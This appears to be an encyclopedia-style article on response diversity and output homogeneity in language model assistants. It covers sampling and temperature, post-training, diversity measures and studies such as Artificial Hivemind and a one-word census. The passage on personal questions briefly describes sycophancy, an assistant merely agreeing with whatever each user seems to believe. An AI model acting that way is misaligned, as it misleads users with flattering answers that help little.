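# Response diversity and output homogeneity in language model assistants

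## What it means for an assistant's answers to vary

Language model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions from a very large number of people, and they often give different people the same answer to an open question. The request "Pick a word" is a simple example, since any word would do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave this request to 105 models from more than twenty developers, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

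Response diversity is the degree to which answers to the same request differ in content, and its opposite is homogeneity. The most common answer to a question is the modal answer, and the fraction of all answers that it accounts for is its modal share. For example, "serendipity" is the modal answer to "Pick a word", with a modal share of 46%. Researchers speak of mode collapse when a model's output concentrates on one or a few answers although many would be acceptable. Homogeneity matters more for questions about a career, a quarrel or a moral problem than for a request to pick a word, because a common answer could push many people the same way at once. But people often need an assistant to give the same answer every time, as with arithmetic.

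### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes how it generates text. The model takes the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, usually until it draws a token that marks the end.

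The formula contains a setting called temperature. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities that it learned in training. Suppose that three words then have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero the top word takes everything. At very high temperatures every token in the vocabulary becomes almost equally likely, nonsense included. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains why the unlikely tokens cause trouble: each is rare, but there are so many that together they come up often enough to make a text incoherent.

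*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a model as a tree of possible texts, in which each branch is a next token and each complete answer is a path to a leaf. Two users who type identical prompts start at the same point in the tree. If random sampling picks different tokens for them, the probabilities of later tokens can differ too, and the users get different text. They may still get the same answer, because different branches can lead to the same one. If nearly all the probability lies on paths that end in "serendipity", sampling will produce "serendipity" nearly every time.

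Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes these differences mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which it adds numbers. This shifts the tokens' scores very slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so the rest of the text can differ for reasons unrelated to who the user is or what they need.

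### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. Developers first train a base model only to continue text, by predicting the next token across a corpus that Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions of the same kind, since both occur in its training text. All the training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

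Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is post-training on example requests paired with answers that demonstrate what an assistant should write. The model is still trained to predict the next token. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 120,000 Reddit posts, each paired with a summary, in an experiment on summarising.

Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. Kirk and colleagues used about 64,000 such comparisons for the summaries. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, while a penalty keeps its probabilities close to those of a reference model, usually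 the version produced by SFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against a reference model.

In reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards from a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Krishnamurthy points out that this method does not work for creative writing or conversational manners, because no program can verify that a story is good.

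### Samples, wordings, users and models

Answers can vary in four ways, and a finding about one of them may not hold for the others.

Within-model variation is the difference among one model's responses to the same prompt, sampled many times in separate, fresh conversations. Homogeneity is hard for users to notice because they normally see only one sample. Someone who asks for a word and gets "serendipity" has no way of knowing that the next person got it too.

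Rewording a request can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. In Parikh's census, "diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" and 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone", though only 44 of the models received the second wording. A test that uses one phrasing may therefore show much more or much less homogeneity than people encounter when they each ask in their own way.

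Users differ in their earlier chats, saved memory and stated instructions as well as in how they word their questions, and the model's input may include all of this material. Using it to adapt answers to a user is called personalisation. Finally, answers differ between models. This between-model variation matters to anyone who consults another assistant for a second opinion.

A model that always gives the same answer can still add to the variety between models. When asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight samples, but gouda was not the usual choice of the other models. Models can also vary their own answers without differing much from one another. If several models each spread their answers over the same five cheeses, a person who asked three of them would learn little more than by asking one of them three times.

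### Different words for the same idea

An assistant can word its answer differently every time and still make the same point. One of the clearest examples comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by a researcher who writes as Janus. The post examined text-davinci-002, then a current OpenAI model. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied, in slightly different words, that the question had no single answer. Janus then rewrote parts of a reply by hand and had the model continue from the altered text at temperature zero. Several quite different alterations still led to the same conclusion, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. After one of them, the final sentence was identical word for word.

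Each of those replies looks open-minded on its own, and their uniformity appears only in comparison. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on variation in model output, distinguishes between presenting several viewpoints within one response and giving different responses on different occasions. On Dhingra's reading of the literature, current models tend to give a consolidated answer that mentions many views, and vary less from one response to the next.

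Dhingra cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found that stories with clearly different wording still shared most of their plot elements. An online commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a 2023 reply to Janus, had made a similar point about a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model may have many possible next words at each step, and its path to the wedding may be unpredictable, so counting the options word by word would suggest variety that a reader would not find.

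What counts as a real difference also depends on the request. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) call two responses functionally diverse if a user would perceive them as meaningfully different for the task. For example, two solutions to an equation may differ in method, while two stories should differ in plot or setting and not only in vocabulary. A small user study supported the way they categorized tasks on this basis.

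### When variety is wanted and when it is a fault

Dhingra's survey sorts tasks by what people want from them. Variation counts as error when the aim is factual correctness. It counts as a vulnerability when the aim is safety, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon should still refuse when the request is reworded or put in another language. Variation is mostly welcome when the aim is to be useful or stimulating to a user. When the aim is to represent different groups fairly, uniform answers are a failure because they leave people out.

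How much an assistant's answers should vary depends on the request. The answer to a sum should never change, though the explanation may. Two people who describe the same patient should get the same drug dose, and a dose that changed from one sample to the next would be dangerous. But the dose should vary with the facts about the patient, since a child and an adult may need different amounts. Dhingra cites evidence that leaving out age or race to avoid stereotypes can make medical answers less accurate. Stories should vary even when the request is the same. A thousand people who ask for a bedtime story should not all get versions of one plot, and someone who asks five times wants five different stories.

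Contested value questions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, are harder. Dhingra treats convergence on one society's values as a fault, and cites studies in which models' default answers are closest to the norms of the United States and of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Random variation would not necessarily fix this. A person who gets "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday gains nothing from the difference, and may reasonably trust the assistant less. Useful variety here probably means giving users access to the main positions and the reasons for them.

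Good answers to a personal question, such as whether to move to another city for a job, differ because people's circumstances differ. According to Dhingra, an assistant in conversation should treat different users differently and give each user answers consistent with the preferences they have already expressed. But an assistant that merely agreed with whatever each user seemed to believe, a fault known as sycophancy, would give very diverse answers that helped little.

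Many requests call for consistency in some parts of the answer and variety in others. In Dhingra's example, "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?", the medical facts and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the answer should offer a wide range of treatments. Scoring a whole answer as too uniform or too varied therefore makes little sense without asking which part ought to vary. The survey gives no rule for cases where the aims truly conflict. Dhingra presents the four groups as the main ones in current research and does not claim that they cover everything.

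### Early reports and first experiments

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks. In November 2022 Janus applied it to the behaviour of text-davinci-002, a language model with a marked preference for 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. Janus's post first attributed the behaviour to RLHF, but was later corrected to say that OpenAI had trained the model on the same human feedback by a different method. The 2023 reply, also from Conjecture, found that the preference for 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Outsiders could not determine whether RLHF was the cause while the training of these models was secret. Later that year Kirk and colleagues trained their own models and compared the stages of training. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 texts, and found that summaries of the same text differed much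 less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT alone. A third measure, based on logical contradiction, showed no meaningful difference, and neither did their first trials on general instructions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, separated the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

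## How variety is measured

Researchers measure response diversity by collecting several answers to the same request and computing a number from them. The measures vary mainly in which differences between answers they count. Rios-Sialer describes the diversity of a group as roughly the average rarity of its members, but argues that this means little until someone states which differences matter. One-word answers largely avoid this problem, so they are the easiest place to start.

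### Exact match on one-word answers

In Parikh's census, every prompt ended with an instruction to reply with only one word. Software reduced each reply to one lower-case word and merged plurals and spelling variants. If a model wrote "A common color is blue" instead, its answer counted as "blue". Two answers counted as the same if their words matched. The result was a list of answers with the share of each.

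Entropy summarises such a list. If p_i is the share of answer i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_i p_i log2 p_i

The quantity −log2 p_i is the surprisal of an answer. It is 1 bit for an answer with a share of one half and 3 bits for a share of one eighth, so entropy is the average surprisal of the answers in the list. The effective number of answers is

N = 2^H

which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy.

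Suppose eight people ask a model to name a fruit. Six get apple, one gets mango and one gets banana. Apple has a share of 0.75 and contributes 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.31 bits. Mango and banana each contribute 0.125 × 3, or 0.375 bits. The entropy is 1.06 bits, and the effective number is 2^1.06, or about 2.1.

An effective number near two can mean two equally common answers, or one dominant answer and a few rare ones, as with these fruits. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, read the effective number together with the modal share, which is 75% here. Sample size also limits the effective number. Eight answers can never give a value above eight, however varied the model's output is, so a fair comparison needs sets of the same size.

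Entropy describes a single set of answers. To find how far one model's answers depart from those of other models, Parikh calculates their surprisal under the pooled answers of all the other models. The score of an answer a is

s(a) = −log2 [ (c(a) + 1) / (F + V) ]

Here c(a) is the number of times other models gave the answer, F is the total number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers among theirs and the model's own. The model's answer-choice surprisal is the mean of s(a) over all its answers to all the prompts. Without the added 1, an answer no other model gave would have an infinite score. If F is 990 and V is 10, an answer the others gave 499 times scores 1 bit, one they gave 124 times scores 3 bits, and one they never gave scores about 10 bits.

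A model can get a high surprisal score because its most frequent answers are unusual or because it gives many different answers. Across the census, surprisal correlated at 0.85 with the number of different answers per sample, so Parikh also scored each model on its most frequent answer alone. The scores also depend on which models are in the pool.

A one-word limit can change the answers models give. When the prompt asked for a painter in one word, 59% of answers were Picasso, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common answer when models could reply at any length. The limit made little difference for ordinary categories. Among trees, for example, oak made up 94% of one-word answers and 95% of answers of any length. Exact matching can't measure variety in paragraphs of advice, because two paragraphs almost never match word for word.

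### Variation within and between models

Pooling the answers of several models can hide where the variety comes from. Suppose model A always answers apple and model B always answers mango, while models C and D each split their answers evenly between apple and mango. If each model contributes the same number of answers, both pairs produce a pool that is half apple and half mango, with an entropy of 1 bit and two effective answers.

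Individually, models A and B each have an entropy of zero, and C and D each have 1 bit. Subtracting the average within-model entropy from the pooled entropy leaves the between-model part, which is 1 bit for A and B and zero for C and D.

Schaeffer and colleagues borrow the names ecologists use for these levels when comparing plots of a forest: alpha for diversity within plots, beta for diversity between plots and gamma for total diversity. Each model corresponds to a plot.

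### Word sequences, embeddings and contradictions

For longer answers, the simplest measures count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. If a model writes "It was a fire" five times, the set contains 15 two-word sequences, of which 3 are different, so the score is 0.2. Longer texts tend to repeat more sequences, which lowers the score regardless of how varied the ideas are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a version that corrects for the number of different sequences expected from random drawing.

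The larger problem with word-based scores is that they count a change of wording alone as variety. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", which share no word sequences but tell a latecomer the same thing. Word-based scores also stop rising early. In *One Model, Many Modes*, a November 2026 paper on creative writing, they came close to their maximum for sets that a language model judge had rated only 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, while embedding distance kept rising over all five levels.

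An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine between the vectors representing two answers is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers average the cosine over all pairs of answers and subtract the average from 1 to get a diversity score.

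Very different sets of answers can have the same mean pairwise cosine similarity. If nine answers are identical and a tenth is unrelated, with a cosine of 0 to the rest, then 36 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and 9 have a cosine of 0, so the mean is 0.8. Ten slight rewordings of one answer, each with a cosine of 0.8 to every other, also have a mean of 0.8, though they contain only one idea.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures based on embeddings. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. A good measure should rank these collections correctly by diversity. The average distance between pairs, the most common measure, did well on artificial data, but its correlation with the correct ranking fell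 to about half on real sentences. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best, with an average correlation of 0.88. Results also depended on the embedding model, and one designed to capture style could not detect differences in topic. The tests used single encyclopaedia sentences, and the measures may behave differently on an assistant's long answers.

Differences in length and formatting can look like differences in content. In a pilot for the census, Parikh measured the spread of embeddings over unrestricted answers, and ernie-4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier. On inspection, the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, ernie-4.5 was more conventional than most models and gave no answer unique to it.

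The Vendi score combines embeddings with the idea of an effective number. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it from a table K of the similarities between all n answers, in which each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself:

VS = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to 1 and replace the shares in the entropy formula. The score is 1 when all the answers are the same and n when they are completely dissimilar. If the similarity is 1 for the same fruit and 0 for different fruits, the non-zero eigenvalues for the eight fruit answers are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the score is again 2.1.

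*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that give rare answers more or less weight. The family is modelled on the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species. For the fruit answers, counting the different fruits gives 3, the entropy version gives 2.1, and a version based on squared shares gives 1.7.

The Vendi score distinguishes between two sets of ten answers that have the same mean cosine similarity of 0.8. It is about 1.4 for a set of nine identical answers and one unrelated answer, and about 2.4 for a set of ten rewordings of one answer, because many small differences add up. These scores may be in the wrong order, since a reader looking for a second idea would prefer the set with the lower score.

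Contradiction scores use a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and predicts whether one implies the other, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. In its basic form, the measure in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives a pair 1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 if neutral. Other versions count neutral pairs as diverse or weight each prediction by the model's confidence. How neutral pairs are scored matters a great deal for stories, since two different plots seldom contradict each other.

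A high contradiction score can also be a sign of error. Karouzos and colleagues found that one model's answers on contested topics still contradicted each other after their phrasing had converged, and could not tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was incoherent. On mathematics problems, the score rose when they stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, which they attribute to more varied wrong answers. When they applied word-based, embedding, contradiction and Vendi measures to the same outputs, the results often disagreed. Variety of wording sometimes rose as variety of meaning fell.

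### Grouping answers by idea

Another option is to group answers that make the same point and count the groups. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this in their benchmark *NoveltyBench*, using 100 prompts they wrote and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

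The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule. They used 1,000 pairs to train a smaller language model as a classifier and kept 100 to test it. To score an assistant, they draw ten answers to a prompt and sort them into groups, taking the answers in order. The classifier compares each answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score is the number of groups at the end, called distinct_k for k answers.

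The benchmark's second score also takes quality into account. A reward model rates each answer, and the rating u_i is converted to a scale from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who asks for another answer with probability p after each one:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ_i p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

The term new_i is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 if it falls in an earlier one. With p = 0.8 and ten answers, a model that gives the same perfect answer every time scores about 2.2 out of 10.

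The classifier is the weak point. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy on the 100 test pairs as 79% in the body of the paper and 71% in the appendix. One mistaken match is enough to hide a new idea, and one missed match adds a group that should not exist. The order of the answers can also affect the count, since an answer may match two others that do not match each other. Finally, distinct_k does not reflect how many answers fall into each group, so six apples, a mango and a banana count as three groups, as would a nearly even split between the three fruits.

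A general-purpose language model can also compare responses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to judge whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information. For solutions to mathematics problems, the paper used a separately trained classifier, which was right on 89% of 200 held-out examples.

Researchers who group responses have to decide how fine the groups should be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and had a language model record what each response compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when they counted every comparison, including those in responses that listed several metaphors, but 1.9 among responses that gave only one. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would change the number again. They still trust such labels,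 which a reader can check against the text, more than a model's ratings of similarity, partly because models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

### Null comparisons and human baselines

Suppose a model's answers to a question have a mean cosine similarity of 0.75. Whether this is high depends on how similar the answers would be if they expressed different ideas, which the null comparison estimates. Schaeffer and colleagues made this comparison with responses from 43 models. The median cosine similarity was about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. For responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, it was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program sorted them using their embeddings.

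Answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic, an approximate length and a conversational tone, all of which raise their cosine similarity regardless of their ideas. Almost any set of sensible answers therefore looks homogeneous when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, and the threshold of 0.8 that an earlier study used as a sign of convergence looks more demanding than it is. Cosine similarity was also only a modest guide to whether two answers shared an idea. A pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

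Claims about change over time need a null comparison too. Parikh compared the answers that 41 models gave in July 2026 with their answers in September and October. The difference, measured by the between-group part of the entropy, was 0.031 bits per category. Two random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028 bits, so the apparent change was hardly more than sampling noise.

Even a good null comparison can't show whether models are more alike than people. Models often compare time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus, and many people asked to complete "as busy as a" would choose the same animal. Researchers need human answers to the same prompts to tell whether a model has narrowed the range of human answers or reproduced it. Human answers would also help with a weakness in the null comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, which comes from model responses and may include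 a style that models share.

Human baselines also have problems. Zhang and colleagues used eight answers per prompt from people at one institution, which probably understates how much people in general differ. Parikh used published records of the first examples that US undergraduates gave for a category around 2004. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, an answer the models almost never gave. Each student also contributed one answer, while each model contributed eight. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model, which gave 2.2 effective answers for the models and 8.9 for the students. Collecting new human answers online is now difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

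### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant ran an early systematic test of whether diversity measures capture content. They asked crowd workers to write five answers to a prompt, as different from each other as possible, and then to rephrase one of them five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. For each of three tasks, they collected 100 sets of each kind and checked how well each measure distinguished the two kinds. They scored the measures by rank correlation, which cannot go much above 0.87 with two equal groups, even for a perfect measure.

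| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Sentence embeddings were the best automatic measure on every task, but people did better. When Tevet and Berant selected sets in which variety of wording did not predict variety of content, all the embedding-based measures did worse, because part of their apparent sensitivity to meaning had come from wording.

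A different test on the same tasks ranked the measures in nearly the reverse order. Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of a language model and checked which measures rose with it. The measure of distinct word sequences had correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature, while human ratings had correlations of 0.69 to 0.81. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording. A researcher who validated a measure against temperature alone would therefore choose one that is poor at detecting differences in ideas.

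Human judgement is an imperfect standard as well. In pilot trials, raters marked a set as less diverse when its answers were poor, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality separately and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Rating a whole set worked better than averaging the ratings of each pair. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that people agreed less about genre, tone and style than about quality. Across all the paper's questions, a language model judge agreed with the combined human labels 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that a model's diversity ratings for short sentences about everyday situations matched those of expert annotators 80.6% of the time.

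These results suggest that model judges are now useful for short texts and well-defined questions, but the choice of measure still affects the findings. *One Model, Many Modes* compared judge, embedding and word-based diversity scores across 60 experimental conditions and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.67, with the lowest between the judge and word-based scores. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has yet repeated Tevet and Berant's kind of test on the scale of current claims about homogeneity, with real users' open questions, current embedding models and many responses to each prompt.

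## How alike the answers are, within one assistant and across rivals

The best-known study of homogeneity uses real requests from chatbot users. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and used a language model to pick out the open-ended ones, meaning those with many acceptable answers. They call the resulting 26,070 requests Infinity-Chat. Most (58%) were for creative content, and many others were for an explanation of a concept or help learning a skill. The team then chose 100 requests, checked by hand that they were open-ended, and sent each one 50 times to more than 70 models, of which they describe 25 in detail.

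Jiang and colleagues use "Artificial Hivemind" to mean both that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models tend to give similar answers. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, according to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington computer science school where Jiang is a doctoral student. Schaeffer and colleagues have since challenged the interpretation of the paper's main measurements.

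### Repetition within one model

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. This top-p setting limits the choice of each token to the most probable ones, just enough of them to reach 90% of the total probability. The team converted the responses to embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses from the same model to the same request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request, and 0.9 in 44%.

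Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar figure from a different, mostly newer set of models. They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics, 50 times per topic, and responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. But responses to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, so we can't tell from an average of 0.8 how often a model repeats an idea.

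The repetition is clearer in one-word answers. Across eight samples per prompt in Parikh's census, GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 different answers on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 1.4. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, gave about five. Someone who repeated a question to either large assistant would therefore usually have got the same word back.

### Similarity between models

Jiang and colleagues compared responses from different models and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, though a different company built each model. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your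 Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The team also pooled all 1,250 responses to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight different models on average. If every model kept to its own kind of answer, all 50 could come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22. Nobody has measured the count for 25 writers working independently, so the figure is hard to read as evidence of a hivemind.

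Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated what models say from how they say it. They collected at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to 279 Infinity-Chat requests, and compared them on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they computed three average distances: between two responses of the same model to a request (D_intra), between responses of two different models to a request (D_inter), and between random pairs from the whole collection (D_random). They combined these into one score:

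N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as a random pair. For whole-response embeddings, the distance was 0.101 within the same model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. This gives an N of 0.91, the highest of the 25 measures.

This figure probably exaggerates how alike the answers are. Randomly paired answers mostly respond to different requests, so D_random is very large and brings N closer to 1. Yet the distance between models was 74% greater than the distance within a model. Qiu and colleagues therefore use N only to rank the measures, and publish the raw distances alongside it.

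Another of their measures matches each sentence in either response to the closest sentence in the other. On this measure, the distance between models was only 22% greater than the distance within one. Sentence matching is probably the better guide to content. Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with sentence matching and 0.42 with whole-response embeddings. For these models, then, a person would have found only somewhat more new material by asking a second assistant than by asking the first one again.

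The models differed much more in wording. N was 0.34 for one measure of shared word sequences and only about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close a response. Users may notice that two assistants sound different but miss that both made the same points. Most of the 18 models were small, because the method needs thousands of responses from each, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

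### How much of the similarity comes from shared ideas

As a reference point for their similarity scores, Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter null comparison, using pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% also passed the 0.8 threshold when the language model sorted the responses, and 32% did when the clustering program sorted them. A pair can therefore pass the threshold even when one response is a metaphor about a river and the other is a metaphor about a thief.

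Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. In one of their runs, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the higher null figure and 3.1 times the lower one. That run used min-p sampling, and their figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. So responses from these models do resemble each other more than responses with different ideas would, but by a much smaller margin than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to their requests, so their data can't show whether the models' responses are more alike than people's.

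In the Hivemind paper's most striking example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 responses to a request for a metaphor about time. The points fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Such a plot compresses embeddings with many hundreds of dimensions into two. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise, the two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation among responses, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Clustering programs that used far more of the information produced different numbers of groups. On the responses that Jiang's team had shared, which came from 43 of the original models, two programs found four or five groups and a third found more than forty.

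Reading the responses gives a clearer result than clustering them. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the 2,150 responses that Jiang's team had shared according to what each one compared time to, as they did with their own 750 metaphors.

| Comparison | New responses (15 models) | Original responses (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

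The columns do not add up to 100% because the table omits rarer comparisons and some responses offered several metaphors. In the new responses, a sculptor came second at 18.4%. Both sets contain one dominant image and many rare ones, and the weaver is uncommon even among the rare ones.

This pattern is at least as homogeneous as two clusters would be. Because 80.5% of responses included a river, two people who each received a random response would both get a river about 65% of the time. The less common metaphors come largely from responses that listed several for the user to choose from, which five of the 15 models tended to do. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

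Time is also an unusually uniform topic. It had the highest within-model similarity of the twelve topics, including love, silence and the internet, that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed before collecting any data. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that a language model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. These figures are approximate because the model could not assign a core idea to about a fifth of the responses.

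Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but the current text of their paper is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. The caption to the plot once described "just two primary clusters" and now describes two "visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". In another caption, they now warn that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". With these changes, they concede much of the criticism of their measurements, but the changes do not affect the finding that one image dominates.

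### One-word answers

Parikh's census avoids the dispute over embeddings because it counts exact words. In 28 of its 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses across all 105 models. Sahara made up 99% of the deserts named, quartz 98% of the minerals and hammer 95% of the tools. The median share for the most common answer was 58%. Answers varied most in categories with no obvious example. Honesty was the most common virtue with only 23%, and the most common reptile had 27%.

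"Pick a word" allowed the widest choice of all, and the models gave 122 different words. But 46% of the answers were "serendipity", while the next most common word, "apple", made up 5%.

Parikh compared the models' answers with a database of word frequencies and found that models do not simply name the word that occurs most often in the text they learned from. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that the models chose. The modal answer had the highest word frequency among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had drawn from those same answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal share would have averaged 12%, but it averaged 63%. More frequent words did tend to receive more answers, but frequency does not explain why one answer dominates.

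The assistants that most people use are slightly more homogeneous than the rest, so small or obscure models do not account for the effect. Among the 87 models from major American, Chinese and business-oriented developers, the modal share averaged 64%, and 49% of the answers to "Pick a word" were "serendipity". Among the other 18 models, the figures were 56% and 28%.

Individual models still differ considerably. Parikh's surprisal score rises as a model's answers become less common among other models. Each extra bit means the answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, and the second-highest was 3.68, for Hermes 4 70B. American frontier models averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese models 1.59. Models tuned by enthusiasts, or by developers to play characters, averaged 2.50. The scores describe the models as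 providers serve them and depend partly on sampling and reasoning settings.

A high score does not always mean useful variety. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% appeared in no other model's output. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as pectolite for a mineral. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as barometer for a type of weather. Twenty-seven models gave no unique answers.

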